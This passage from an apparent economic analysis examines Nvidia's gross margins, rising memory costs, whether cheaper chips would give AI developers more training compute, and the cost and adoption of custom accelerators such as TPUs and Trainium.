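Kress announced the change on 26 August 2026, in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). She said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. She forecast a gross margin of 74% for the quarter to October 2026, a low of 71% to 72% for the quarter to January 2027, and 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028.

The October quarter turned out better than forecast, at 74.8%, but in November Nvidia repeated the other two figures.

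The margin falls first because Nvidia's costs change sooner than its prices. Nvidia accepted orders at agreed prices before memory became so expensive, and Tom's Hardware reports that it is honouring those prices. Price increases take effect in the quarter that begins in February 2027, but Nvidia hasn't published their size or which products they cover.

At a margin of 74.8%, a product that sells for $100 costs $25.20 to make. At 71.5%, the middle of the forecast for January, it costs $28.50, an increase of 13% if the price stays the same. On the $130 billion of revenue that Nvidia expects for the quarter, the difference between the two margins is about $4.3 billion.

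A rise of about a third in the price of HBM would be enough to cause this increase by itself. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $24.3 billion of HBM in 2025. That is roughly 39% of Nvidia's total cost of products sold, which was about $62 billion in the nearly identical fiscal year 2026, so a one-third rise in HBM prices would add about 13% to the total. Nvidia also buys other kinds of memory, which have become more expensive too. Some of the increase may come from the move to Rubin, since new chips tend to have low yields at first and Rubin uses more expensive 3-nanometre wafers.

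Nvidia may earn as much gross profit per product as before even if its margin recovers only to 72% or 73%. Suppose it raises the price of the $100 product by exactly the extra cost, to $103.30. Its gross profit is then $74.80, the same as in October, and its margin is 72.4%, which is within the range it forecasts for fiscal 2028. To get back to a margin of 74.8%, it would have to charge $113.

Nvidia's costs will probably rise further, so the actual price increases could be larger. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*, an analyst firm's account of the August results, reports that customers have received notice of price increases above 15% for AI servers in some cases. If the price of the example product rose 15%, to $115, a margin of 72.5% would leave $31.60 for production costs and $83.40 in gross profit, up from $74.80 before the increases. Nvidia can therefore charge more for the same chip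 and earn more from it while reporting a lower margin than before.

### Profit inside Nvidia's costs

Nvidia's production cost includes its suppliers' profits. TSMC reported a gross margin of 62.3% for the last quarter of 2025. Micron's was 56% in the quarter to November 2025. SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, had an operating margin of 58% at the end of 2025. Operating margin deducts research and overheads as well as production cost, so SK Hynix's gross margin was higher. These figures cover everything each company sells, and memory prices have risen a great deal since.

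Counting losses in packaging, Nvidia pays about $2,200 per B200 for dies and packaging, nearly all of it to TSMC, and about $3,700 for memory. At TSMC's gross margin of 62% and Micron's of 56%, a rough calculation puts the gross profit in these payments at about $1,400 for TSMC and $2,050 for the memory makers, together more than half of the $6,400.

| Where $35,000 for a B200 goes | Amount |
|---|---|
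| Nvidia's gross profit | $28,600 |
| TSMC's gross profit | $1,400 |
| Memory makers' gross profit | $2,050 |
| Everything else | $2,950 |

The split assumes that suppliers earn their average margin on the parts they sell to Nvidia. They might earn more on HBM and advanced packaging, which are scarce, or less, because Nvidia buys in very large quantities. The last row also includes some profit, such as that of ASML and circuit board makers.

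Memory makers' margins change the most over time. In fiscal 2023, when memory was in surplus, Micron's gross margin was about −9%, meaning it sold its products for less than they cost to make. A shortage raises margins. Much of the extra money Nvidia will pay for memory in 2027 will go to the memory makers as profit, even if a gigabyte of HBM takes no more silicon or labour to make than before.

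## Whether lower margins would give developers more compute

If Nvidia started selling every accelerator for what it costs to make, the price of a B200 would drop from about $35,000 to $6,400, and many developers would want several times as many. How many they got would depend on how many more the factories could make.

### Selling at cost

In the short run, lower prices would not increase the supply of chips, because the chips that Nvidia will ship over the next few months are already partly made and the memory makers have sold their output. Nvidia would have far more willing buyers than chips and would have to choose among them by some means other than price, such as a queue, a quota or past loyalty.

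If Nvidia sold its chips at cost, the buyers it chose would keep most of the difference. A reseller could buy a B200 for $6,400 and sell it for close to $35,000, because the buyers who used to pay that much would still be willing to. A cloud company could do the same through its rents. In the 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel puts the full cost of owning an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years and says some AI developers had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour. If Nvidia had sold the chip at cost, about $25,000 less than its usual price, the owner's cost would have been roughly 83 cents an hour. Developers would still have been competing for the same number of chips, so the rent would have stayed near $2.40, and the cloud company's profit would have risen from $1.00 an hour to about $1.57.

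If Nvidia sold its chips at cost, a developer that buys its own chips would save money, and one that Nvidia favoured could train a larger model on chips that would otherwise have gone to somebody else. Developers as a whole would have no more compute. Some of the gain might also go to Nvidia's suppliers. Memory makers, for example, could charge Nvidia more, knowing that buyers would accept the higher price, and Nvidia's at-cost price would gradually rise.

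Over three years or more, output could grow because Nvidia's suppliers would have time to build factories. But if Nvidia sold its chips at cost, TSMC would earn no more per wafer, and Nvidia would have no profit to guarantee large orders. Output would grow faster only if TSMC and the memory makers believed the extra demand would last, or if buyers used part of their savings to pay these suppliers in advance.

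### Market power and scarcity rent

A chip's price can be far above its cost because the seller has market power, meaning it can raise the price by holding back output. Lower prices would then lead to more chips. The price can also be far above cost because output can't rise, so buyers bid up the price of a fixed quantity. The extra income the seller earns this way is called a scarcity rent, and lower prices would only change who gets that money.

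Textbook economics gives an idea of how much compute is at stake. A monopolist that is free to choose its output makes the most profit when

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity

where cost is the cost of making one more unit, and elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If Nvidia were such a monopolist, its 75% margin would imply an elasticity of about 1.33. Selling at cost means a quarter of the price, so if buyers responded in the same way all the way down, they would want 4^1.33, or about 6.3 times as many chips. Nvidia used about 69% of the world's HBM in 2025. Making 6.3 times as many of the same chips would have taken more than four times all the HBM produced that year.

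The two explanations lead to different expectations about things that outsiders can observe.

| | Nvidia holds back output | Output cannot rise |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' factories | have spare capacity | are full |
| Nvidia's orders for parts | stay below what suppliers offer | rise as fast as suppliers allow |
| Buyers who accept the price | get chips promptly | may have to wait |
| Companies that rent out chips | earn an ordinary return | may earn much more |
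| The margin once supply catches up | stays high | falls |

Long waits for chips and unusually profitable rentals suggest that Nvidia charges less than the scarcity would allow. If it charged as much as buyers would pay, nobody would queue for chips and cloud providers would earn ordinary returns.

### The evidence from 2023 to 2026

For most of this period, either packaging or memory was sold out. In May 2026, the SemiAnalysis article *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) forecast that demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers would exceed capacity in the second half of the year. Factories for ordinary memory were already running above 90% of capacity. Over the same months, Nvidia more than tripled its supply commitments, which a company trying to restrict its own output would have no reason to do.

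Google's experience in 2025 is also consistent with a chip shortage. According to Dylan Patel, Google asked TSMC for more TPU capacity once it saw how fast demand was growing. TSMC replied that it had sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Google had plenty of money, and it pays a lower margin on TPUs than on Nvidia's chips, so a lower margin would not have gotten it more TPUs. Patel says he pieced this account together from supply-chain data, so the details may be wrong.

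The best evidence for market power comes from the middle of 2025. Packaging had become easier to get, and the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract was falling towards a low in October, according to Nishball and colleagues. But Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 71%, excluding the H20 charge, to 73.4%. If scarce packaging had been the only reason for the margin, it should have fallen. Two facts weaken this evidence: the packaging that Blackwell needs was still scarce, and Nvidia's costs were falling as Blackwell production improved.

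Nvidia's margin before the rush for AI chips also suggests that the company would keep a large margin if the shortage ended. It was about 65% in fiscal 2022, and would have been almost the same in fiscal 2023 without the write-downs, although demand for graphics cards had collapsed by then. Scarcity can't explain a margin that high during a glut. Nvidia sold mostly different products in those years, but as a rough guide, its prices were 2.8 times its costs without a shortage and four times its costs with one. On that basis, an end to the shortage would lower prices by about 30%.

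By 2026 scarcity was the main cause again. Observer reports that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its release. Both figures come from Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who wants customers to believe that chips hold their value. Dylan Patel's figures for the H100 agree with hers, though his firm also has reasons to describe the market as tight.

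A scarcity rent normally goes to whoever owns the scarce resource, here the factories of TSMC and the memory makers rather than Nvidia's designs. Memory makers have raised their prices, but TSMC has not raised its prices nearly as much as it could. Patel says that ASML, which supplies lithography machines, has never raised a machine's price by more than it improved the machine's capability. Nvidia keeps part of the rent because it reserved this manufacturing capacity before others did.

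Reserving capacity can also be a way to exercise market power. Nishball and colleagues argue that Nvidia would gladly pay TSMC more for wafers if that shut out competitors with less money. No factory would stand idle, so the world would have about as many AI chips as before, but more of them would be sold at Nvidia's margin.

Nvidia therefore seems to have market power without using it to restrict output. As long as its suppliers are at full capacity, it earns the most by selling every chip they can make. Its market power will affect the amount of compute only once memory, packaging and wafers are plentiful, because Nvidia could then choose to order less than its suppliers offer.

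### The argument that high margins hold back training

The complaint that training compute is smaller than it could be because margins are high depends on five premises.

1. *Buyers pay far more for chips than the chips cost to make.* This is true of accelerators. But buyers also pay for networking, buildings and power equipment, and the production cost itself contains profits for TSMC and the memory makers, which would remain if Nvidia gave up its own.

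2. *Developers would get more compute if chips were cheaper.* Developers that rent benefit only if the clouds lower their rents. The largest ones were also not very short of money in early 2026. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Dylan Patel, pointed out that OpenAI had just raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion, when a year's rent for a gigawatt of computing was $10 billion to $13 billion. Each company used 2 to 2.5 gigawatts at the time. On the other hand, Anthropic had signed fewer contracts than it might have because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue disappointed. Lower prices would have made those contracts less risky.

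3. *The factories could make the extra chips.* They couldn't have done so in 2026, and a new factory takes two to three years. The premise becomes more plausible for chips delivered from 2028 onwards.

4. *The extra chips would go into training.* Many would serve users instead. Dylan Patel estimated that if Anthropic kept adding $6 billion of yearly revenue a month, it would need about four more gigawatts within ten months just for inference, with no growth in its capacity for research and training.

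5. *The margin does nothing to increase supply.* Defenders of high margins dispute this one directly. They argue that the profit pays for research, advance payments and new capacity, all of which add to future compute.

The third premise is the weakest for the years up to 2027. If the factories can't make more chips, it doesn't matter how many developers would buy them. After 2027, the fifth premise matters more, because suppliers have time to respond to the money they receive.

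### What the margin pays for

Nvidia spends only about a tenth of its gross profit on research and other operating expenses. In the quarter to October 2026, it could have covered these expenses and the cost of its products with $38.4 billion of revenue, a third of its actual revenue of $115.8 billion. Its gross margin would then have been 24%. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter through dividends and share repurchases, three times its operating expenses.

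However, a company that only broke even would take fewer risks, because a failed design could ruin it. Expected profits also give rivals a reason to design competing chips. These are good arguments for a margin above 24%, but they hardly justify one of 75%.

A stronger argument is that lower margins would limit new capacity. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion over several years, and they accept such promises because its profits make them believable. Observer's *Nvidia's Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) reports that Kress wants to put "suppliers first" when deciding how to use Nvidia's money. Nvidia also guarantees up to $118 billion of its partners' obligations, such as data centre leases. It could not back commitments on this scale if it sold its chips at cost.

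If Nvidia's customers paid less for chips, they would have more money to back memory makers through long-term contracts. Some have already offered to finance SK Hynix's production lines. Nvidia may be better at backing memory makers than its customers would be, because one large buyer can plan more easily than ten smaller ones, but it doesn't need to keep most of the profit to do so.

Money can increase supply quickly if it reaches the companies that build things. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project warn against underrating the elasticity of supply in their 2025 essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, using gas turbines for data centres as an example. The three largest turbine makers expected to sell about 100 gigawatts of turbines for $100 billion over five years, while investing around $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If buyers paid twice as much, the extra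 $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment, while power generation would rise only from 7% to 14% of a data centre's cost.

The supply of lithography machines is harder to increase. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips requires the work of about three and a half of ASML's most advanced machines, which together cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs around $50 billion. Buyers could pay ASML twice as much with little effect on their total costs. Even so, he expects ASML's output to rise only from about 70 machines in 2026 to slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, because the lenses and light sources come from specialised suppliers that are slow to expand and have not tried very hard to. The incentive to expand has existed for several years without producing rapid growth, which suggests that either it doesn't reach these suppliers or they aren't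 convinced by it.

### How much money lower margins could save

Setting the factories aside, lower margins would give a developer with a fixed budget a limited gain. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, assumed that once AI companies could no longer increase their spending, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, by a factor of 1.4 a year. One reader objected that chip makers' margins would collapse when investment slowed, so compute would grow faster. The reply gave an estimate of how much difference the margins could make.

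The estimate used a campus of 100,000 H100s. For each chip, the server costs $33,800 and networking costs $8,200 in a standard system of 1,024 chips. Connecting all 100,000 adds perhaps $2,000 per chip. Land, buildings, cooling and power equipment cost about $500 million, or $5,000 per chip, which brings the total to $49,000 per chip. If 90% of the server's price were margin, eliminating it would save $30,400 per chip, or 62% of the total.

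A saving of 62% means that each dollar buys 2.6 times as much compute. To convert a saving s, written as a fraction of the all-in cost, into years of ordinary progress, one asks how long price-performance would take to improve by the same factor:

years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln 1.4

| Change in the server's margin | Saving on all-in cost | Compute per dollar | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 90% to zero | 62% | 2.6× | 2.9 |
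| From 75% to zero | 52% | 2.1× | 2.2 |
| From 75% to 50% | 34% | 1.5× | 1.3 |

The margin cut in the first row is unrealistically large, because no seller would give up its whole margin, and a 90% margin is too high for a complete server with its processors, memory and casing. Competition might bring about the smaller cut in the last row. Another participant in the discussion expected Nvidia's margins mostly to disappear by 2030 and estimated that this would save 30% to 60% of a data centre's cost, which converts to 1.1 to 2.7 years.

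The estimate leaves out profit on networking equipment, much of which Nvidia also sells. If margin made up 75% of the price of both servers and networking, eliminating it would save 67%, equal to 3.3 years. That is about the upper limit, and the milder case in the table equals less than half as many years.

The gain also comes only once, because a seller that has cut its price to cost has no margin left to cut. Price-performance then goes back to improving at its usual rate. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, much faster than price-performance, so a 2.6-fold gain equals only about seven months of that growth.

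Margins are most likely to fall when buyers stop increasing their spending and chips are no longer scarce. Developers would then be short of money rather than chips, so they would spend the savings on more compute. The extra compute would soften a slowdown for a year or two but not prevent it.

### The claim that Nvidia charges too little

Nishball and colleagues disagree with critics of Nvidia's margins and argue that Nvidia could charge a good deal more. By their estimate, the capital cost of a system per watt is $37.4 for the GB300 and $38.1 for Rubin, an increase of 2%, while performance per watt more than doubles. Chip makers usually raise the price per watt with each generation because performance per watt improves. At Rubin's price, a unit of computing power costs roughly half as much as it does with the GB300.

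They also calculate a floor and a ceiling for Rubin's rent. The floor, the lowest rent at which a neocloud would still buy the system, is $4.92 per chip-hour on a five-year contract. That rent gives the neocloud a return of 15.6% a year, the same as on a typical GB300 project. For the ceiling, they assume that customers would pay no more per unit of computing power for Rubin than for the GB300. A GB300 rents for about $0.70 an hour per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of 8-bit speed, and Rubin's peak is 17.5 × 10¹⁵, so the ceiling is $12.25 per chip-hour. They conclude that the gap is large enough for Nvidia to raise server prices by about 40% and still offer a better-than-usual improvement over the last generation.

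The result depends heavily on the number format. Rubin's 8-bit peak is nearly four times the B300's, but its 16-bit peak is only 1.6 times as high, and its power per chip rises by the same factor, from 1,400 to 2,300 watts. Performance per watt therefore doesn't improve in 16-bit arithmetic, so one would expect a nearly flat price per watt. The ceiling falls too. At $0.70 per unit of 8-bit speed, a GB300 rents for $3.15 to $3.50 an hour, depending on which peak one uses, so a customer who needs 16 bits would pay at most about $5.00 to $5.60 for Rubin, barely above the floor. The underpricing claim is convincing for customers who can use 8 bits or who need Rubin's faster memory for inference, because they get much better value, but it is weak for a developer that still trains in 16 bits.

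Nishball and colleagues suggest that Nvidia restrains its prices because competition authorities already watch the company and higher prices would push customers towards other chips. They think Nvidia has more freedom over memory prices, because regulators worry less about them and Rubin's system memory comes in separate modules that Nvidia can price on their own.

SemiAnalysis sells research to investors and repeatedly advertises its cost models in the article. Its claim that Nvidia could raise prices will please investors who own Nvidia shares, and outsiders can't check most of the rents and costs behind it. But SemiAnalysis also made a prediction that later events could test.

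In August 2026, server builders told large customers about price increases planned for 2027. The Business Times' *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%* reports that the increases cover both Rubin and Grace Blackwell systems and depend on how much memory they contain. Higher prices fit the claim, but the reason given in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026) does not. The article attributes the increases to memory costs, citing analysts whose figures imply that contract prices for ordinary memory roughly tripled in the first half of 2026.

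Nvidia's forecast also suggests that it is passing on costs rather than charging as much as buyers would pay. If a system's price rose 40%, from $100 to $140, while it still cost $28.50 to make, the margin would rise from 71.5% to about 80%. Nvidia expects a margin of only 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028.

Even so, the planned increase is evidence that Nvidia had been charging less than it could. If output is fixed and a seller already charges the most that buyers will pay, higher memory costs have to come out of its profit, because they don't change what buyers will pay. Nvidia evidently expects to raise prices without losing sales. But demand grew during 2026, so some of its room to raise prices may be new. The later rise in Hopper and B300 rents also supports Nishball and colleagues, because clouds earned more from chips they had already bought.

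If Nvidia charges too little, its price increase won't reduce the number of chips made in 2027. The factories will produce as many as they can, and Nvidia and the memory makers will receive money that would otherwise have gone to cloud providers.

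## Chips designed by the companies that use them

A company that needs a large enough number of accelerators can design its own instead of paying Nvidia's margin. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI do this. But none of them manufactures its own chips, so each still pays a design partner, a foundry and memory makers, all of which earn a profit.

### Who earns what on a custom chip

Broadcom lays out Google's TPUs, orders them from the factories, and adds its own circuits, such as the links that carry data between chips. It has six customers for custom chips, which it calls XPUs.

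Broadcom's semiconductor business had a gross margin of about 67% in the quarter to 2 August 2026, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the company's September earnings call. Broadcom's finance chief first said 76%, then corrected herself. The lower figure is consistent with the accounts, since operating expenses of 6% of revenue and an operating margin of 61% add up to 67%.

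XPUs' margin is probably below that average. They brought in about $12.2 billion of the business's $20.8 billion in revenue, and the rest came from network switches and other chips. If XPUs earn the 60% margin that Epoch AI estimates for TPUs, the other products must earn about 77% to produce that average. Broadcom says XPUs lower its margin partly because they contain more and more memory, which it has to buy from other companies.

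Amazon's partner Marvell has a lower gross margin. Marvell (2026) reported 58.4% for the quarter to October, or 52.8% under standard accounting rules. The company expects 59% to 60% in its fiscal 2028, according to MarketBeat's *What Marvell Technology (MRVL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. These figures cover the whole company, including optical parts and switches, so they are only a rough guide to the margin on its custom chips.

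Google has also hired MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, whose gross margin was a little under 50% in 2025. That year, The Information reported that Google chose MediaTek partly because it charged less per chip than Broadcom. For the eighth TPU generation, Broadcom supplies the inference chip, the 8i, and MediaTek supplies the training chip, the 8t.

| Seller | Gross margin | Price of a chip that costs $1,000 to make |
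|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, on a B200 | about 80% | $5,000 |
| Broadcom, all semiconductors | 67% | $3,030 |
| Broadcom, TPUs only (estimate) | 60% | $2,500 |
| Marvell, whole company | 58.4% | $2,400 |
| MediaTek, whole company | just under 50% | just under $2,000 |

Google pays only its partner's margin on the chips it uses itself, but a developer that rents TPUs from Google also pays Google's margin. If Google added a 40% margin to Broadcom's 60%, the $1,000 chip would cost the developer $4,170. The two margins together would make up 76% of that price, nearly as much as Nvidia's margin on a B200.

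Anthropic avoids part of this because Broadcom now delivers TPUs to it directly as well as to Google. Google presumably still charges something for its design. Epoch AI has so far valued TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers, but plans to use an average price across all customers once outside sales become significant.

### How many chips justify a design

The fixed cost of designing a chip is the same whether a company then orders a thousand or a million of them. The number needed to recover it is

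break-even number of chips = fixed design cost ÷ saving per chip

Reuters reported in February 2025, citing industry sources, that designing one version of a chip for an ambitious programme could cost $500 million, and that software and surrounding hardware could double that. Suppose a custom chip matches the B200 and also costs $6,400 to make. If the partner's margin is 60%, the company would pay $16,000 per chip, which is $19,000 less than the B200's price of $35,000. It would recover $500 million after about 26,000 chips and $1 billion after about 53,000. At Broadcom's average margin of 67%, recovering $1 billion would take about 64,000 chips.

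Google takes delivery of 800,000 TPUs a quarter, so it passes this point, 53,000 chips, in about six days. A start-up that needs 10,000 accelerators would spend $100,000 per chip on design alone.

The rule leaves out several factors that can make a good project a bad one. The custom chip may have lower utilisation, perhaps because its software is less mature. If it does only 80% as much useful work as a B200, the company needs 1.25 chips to replace each B200, and 1.25 times as much networking, building space and power equipment. These cost roughly $15,000 per chip in the H100 campus described earlier. The chip may also arrive late. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, a chip that is a year late competes with Nvidia products that offer a B200's worth of computing for $25,000.

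| Case, with $1 billion of fixed cost | Saving per B200 replaced | Number of B200s to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $19,000 | 53,000 |
| 80% as much useful work | $11,250 | 89,000 |
| One year late | $9,000 | 111,000 |
| Both | $1,250 | 800,000 |

Either problem alone roughly doubles the break-even number, which a hyperscaler could still reach, but together they almost eliminate the saving. The design may also fail completely. If one attempt in three fails, a company has to pay for an average of 1.5 attempts per working design. Meanwhile, it has to buy Nvidia's chips, possibly after waiting behind other customers.

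Delays are common even for experienced firms. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that his company was already shipping the 8i, although Google had started the MediaTek version earlier. Tan was talking about a competitor, but Nvidia's Blackwell was also delayed.

### What useful training compute costs

The price of a chip is only part of what a developer wants to know. For training, the relevant figure is

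cost per useful FLOP = hourly cost of a chip ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

where the hourly cost includes the chip's share of everything around it. Most of the published comparisons come from companies with something to sell.

In November 2025 SemiAnalysis, using a cost model it sells, estimated that a TPU v7 costs Google 44% less per hour than a GB200. For an outside customer, who also pays Google's margin, it estimated that the TPU costs about 30% less per hour than the GB200 and 41% less than the GB300. The GB300 has slightly higher peak 8-bit throughput than the TPU, so at equal utilisation the customer saves about 36% per useful operation compared with the GB300. The saving disappears if the customer's utilisation on TPUs is less than 64% of its utilisation on GB300s, for example if it gets less than about 26% on TPUs and 40% on GB300s.

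There is no sign that TPUs do that badly on utilisation. In 2022, Google reported 46% for its PaLM model on the TPU v4. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. The models and chips differ too much for a proper comparison. Google's engineers also know TPUs better than any customer does, so customers may get lower utilisation.

Broadcom's revenue gives a rough check on the chip price. Dividing its $12.2 billion in XPU revenue by Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 TPUs gives about $15,000 per chip. Blending in Broadcom's forecast for the next quarter, to better match the calendar quarter, raises this to about $18,000. The true price is probably lower, since part of the revenue came from other customers' chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per TPU v7, these prices work out to about $6,500 to $7,800 per H100-equivalent, compared with $17,000 to $18,000 for a GB300. This saving of more than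 half on the chip is consistent with SemiAnalysis' figure of a 44% saving on the hourly cost, because buildings and power cost Google about the same with either chip.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that a custom chip does the work of a GPU at less than half the cost. He was answering Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, who had calculated that Broadcom earns $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity, while a competitor had suggested something like $40 billion. The two figures cover different goods, because Nvidia sells most of its accelerators in complete racks, while Broadcom's customers buy many of the other parts elsewhere. CRN reports that customers also use Broadcom's newer switches with GPUs, so some of its AI revenue comes from sites that don't use its custom chips.

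A financing deal suggests a smaller gap. In June 2026, investors put together $35 billion for Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs, three times what Broadcom earns per gigawatt on Rasgon's figures. If the $35 billion pays for a finished site, it is 30% less than the $50 billion Dylan Patel gives for a gigawatt of Rubin. If it pays only for the hardware, the saving is smaller. Neither comparison accounts for how much work each chip does per watt, because a gigawatt measures only power.

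Amazon's best-known claim about Trainium is that Trainium2 offers 30% to 40% better price-performance than its rental servers with Nvidia's H200, which means a 23% to 29% lower cost per unit of work. Amazon sets both rental prices, so it could produce this result by charging more for the Nvidia servers. Buyers can also infer little from the claim about Trainium3, whose peak 16-bit speed is no higher than Trainium2's.

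These estimates make it likely that Google trains models for much less than a company that buys from Nvidia. A developer that rents TPUs or Trainium could reasonably expect to save a quarter to a third, provided its engineers can keep the chips as busy as they would keep GPUs.

### Which frontier models used them

Google has trained its frontier models on TPUs for years. Its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes training the largest one on TPU v4 chips in several data centres. Its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, also lists TPUs as the training hardware. Apple wrote in 2024 that it had trained its server model on 8,192 TPU v4 chips, though that model was far from the frontier.

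Anthropic said in October 2025 that it used TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and it called Amazon its primary training partner. In April 2026 it said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. It hasn't said how much of any one model's training ran on each kind of chip.

Nvidia announced in November 2025 that Anthropic would run on Nvidia infrastructure "for the first time," starting with one gigawatt (Nvidia, 2025). Anthropic had said a month earlier that it already used Nvidia's GPUs, so Nvidia probably meant the first direct agreement between the two companies. The announcement therefore doesn't prove that every earlier Claude model was trained only on TPUs and Trainium.

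Amazon has said that it trained its Nova models on a mix of Trainium and Nvidia chips. No developer seems to have named a frontier model that it trained on Trainium alone, or on AMD chips at all. The evidence of frontier training is conclusive for TPUs, good for Trainium used alongside other chips, and missing for AMD.

### The large contracts

Developers and clouds have since ordered non-Nvidia chips by the gigawatt. Most of the Broadcom figures below are Tan's, from September 2026.

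| Buyer and supplier | Original announcement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, TPUs from Google and Broadcom | October 2025: up to 1 million TPUs, over 1 GW in 2026 | 1 GW in 2026, 5 GW more in 2027 and 10 GW more in 2028 |
| Anthropic, Trainium from Amazon | 2024: Amazon becomes primary training partner | Up to 5 GW, for more than $100 billion over ten years (April 2026) |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño and successors from Broadcom | October 2025: 10 GW by the end of 2029 | 1.3 GW in 2027 and over 5 GW in 2028 |
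| Meta, MTIA chips from Broadcom | – | Three generations by the end of 2027, 3 GW through 2028 |
| OpenAI, AMD | October 2025: 6 GW, the first from late 2026 | No revised total |
| Meta, AMD | February 2026: 6 GW | No revised total |

Broadcom plans to deliver tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs a year under a long-term agreement with Google. But Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, expects Anthropic to overtake Google as Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027.

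The table mixes firm orders with intentions. Tan said his customers want about 30 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028 together, but that some of it may come later because a data centre needs its building and power before it can use the chips. The $100 billion in the Amazon contract also looks too small for five gigawatts over ten years. At $10 billion a year per gigawatt, the lower end of the rents quoted earlier, it would pay for only two years. That sum is probably a minimum that Anthropic expects to exceed.

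Most of the new Broadcom chips are for inference. Tan described the 8i as an inference chip, compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's chips on inference, and said that Meta's next chip was for inference and recommendations. CNA's *Marvell forecasts quarterly revenue largely above estimates* attributes part of the demand for custom chips to the shift from training models to running them. These chips can still help training by generating attempts during reinforcement learning, or by taking over users' requests so that other chips can train models. But not all of the 16 gigawatts in Anthropic's row are for training runs.

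AMD's contracts work differently because AMD sells the same chips to everybody. To win OpenAI's order, it gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI can use the warrants in stages as it takes delivery and as AMD's share price passes set levels, the last being $600. Meta received warrants for the same number of shares on similar terms.

The warrants are in effect a discount. At $200 a share, 160 million shares are worth $32 billion, or $5.3 billion for each of OpenAI's six gigawatts. If a gigawatt of AMD's systems sold for $20 billion, OpenAI would get about 27% of its money back. At $600 a share, the same shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. But OpenAI has to pay for the systems first, and it may receive much less if AMD's shares do badly. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, since each of their shares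 becomes a smaller part of the company.

### The same factories

Custom chips need the same scarce inputs as Nvidia's. Tan expects Broadcom's AI revenue to double to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and again to $230 billion in 2028. He based these forecasts on the leading-edge wafers, HBM and substrates (the boards under the packaged chips) that Broadcom has secured, and says demand in 2027 exceeds what the company can supply. Marvell also says supply is tight, and it is paying suppliers about $1 billion in advance this fiscal year.

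A gigabyte of HBM that goes into a TPU is therefore one that Nvidia can't use. Moving memory to a custom chip could still add computing power if that chip delivered more FLOP/s per gigabyte. In 16-bit arithmetic, a TPU v7 peaks at about 12 × 10¹² FLOP/s per gigabyte, almost the same as the B200. The B300 peaks at about 9 × 10¹², Trainium3 at 5 × 10¹², and Rubin at 14 × 10¹² on Nvidia's announced specifications. Moving memory from the B300 to TPUs would raise total peak computing power by about 30%, though developers pay for the B300's extra memory because large models need it. Moving it to Trainium3 would lower the total.

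Custom chips mainly change who earns the profit, at least while memory supply limits how many chips can be made. Google and Anthropic can train larger models because they pay less per chip and have their own claim on TSMC's output. That leaves fewer wafers and less memory to make chips for companies that depend on Nvidia.

Competition among chip designers adds a little manufacturing capacity. Broadcom is opening its own substrate factory in Singapore in fiscal 2027, which its CEO, Hock Tan, expects to relieve one of the main bottlenecks. Memory makers may also be more willing to add capacity if several chip designers pay in advance, rather than Nvidia alone, because the orders would not all depend on one company's products.

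### Will rivals force Nvidia's margin down?

The break-even calculation suggests how far they could push it. A buyer that wants a million chips and has to spend $1 billion on a design is indifferent between the custom chip and Nvidia's at

$16,000 + $1 billion ÷ 1 million = $17,000

At that price, Nvidia's margin on a B200 would be 62% instead of 82%, close to the 65% it earned company-wide before the rush for AI chips. A buyer of 50,000 chips couldn't credibly threaten to switch to custom chips, because they would cost it $36,000 each. Nvidia could in principle limit price cuts to its largest customers.

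SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could have switched to TPUs, even though it had not used any. Much of the estimated saving came through Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, so it would not appear in Nvidia's gross margin. The estimate depends on treating that investment as a discount, although Nvidia gets shares in return.

Rivals' sales are growing faster than Nvidia's, but from a much smaller base. Broadcom's quarterly AI revenue more than tripled over a year, to $16.7 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110%, to $107.6 billion, in a quarter that ended nearly three months later. Nvidia added about five times as much revenue as Broadcom did. If Broadcom doubles its AI sales in fiscal 2027 while Nvidia grows by the 75% it expects, the ratio of Broadcom's sales to Nvidia's will rise by only about 14%.

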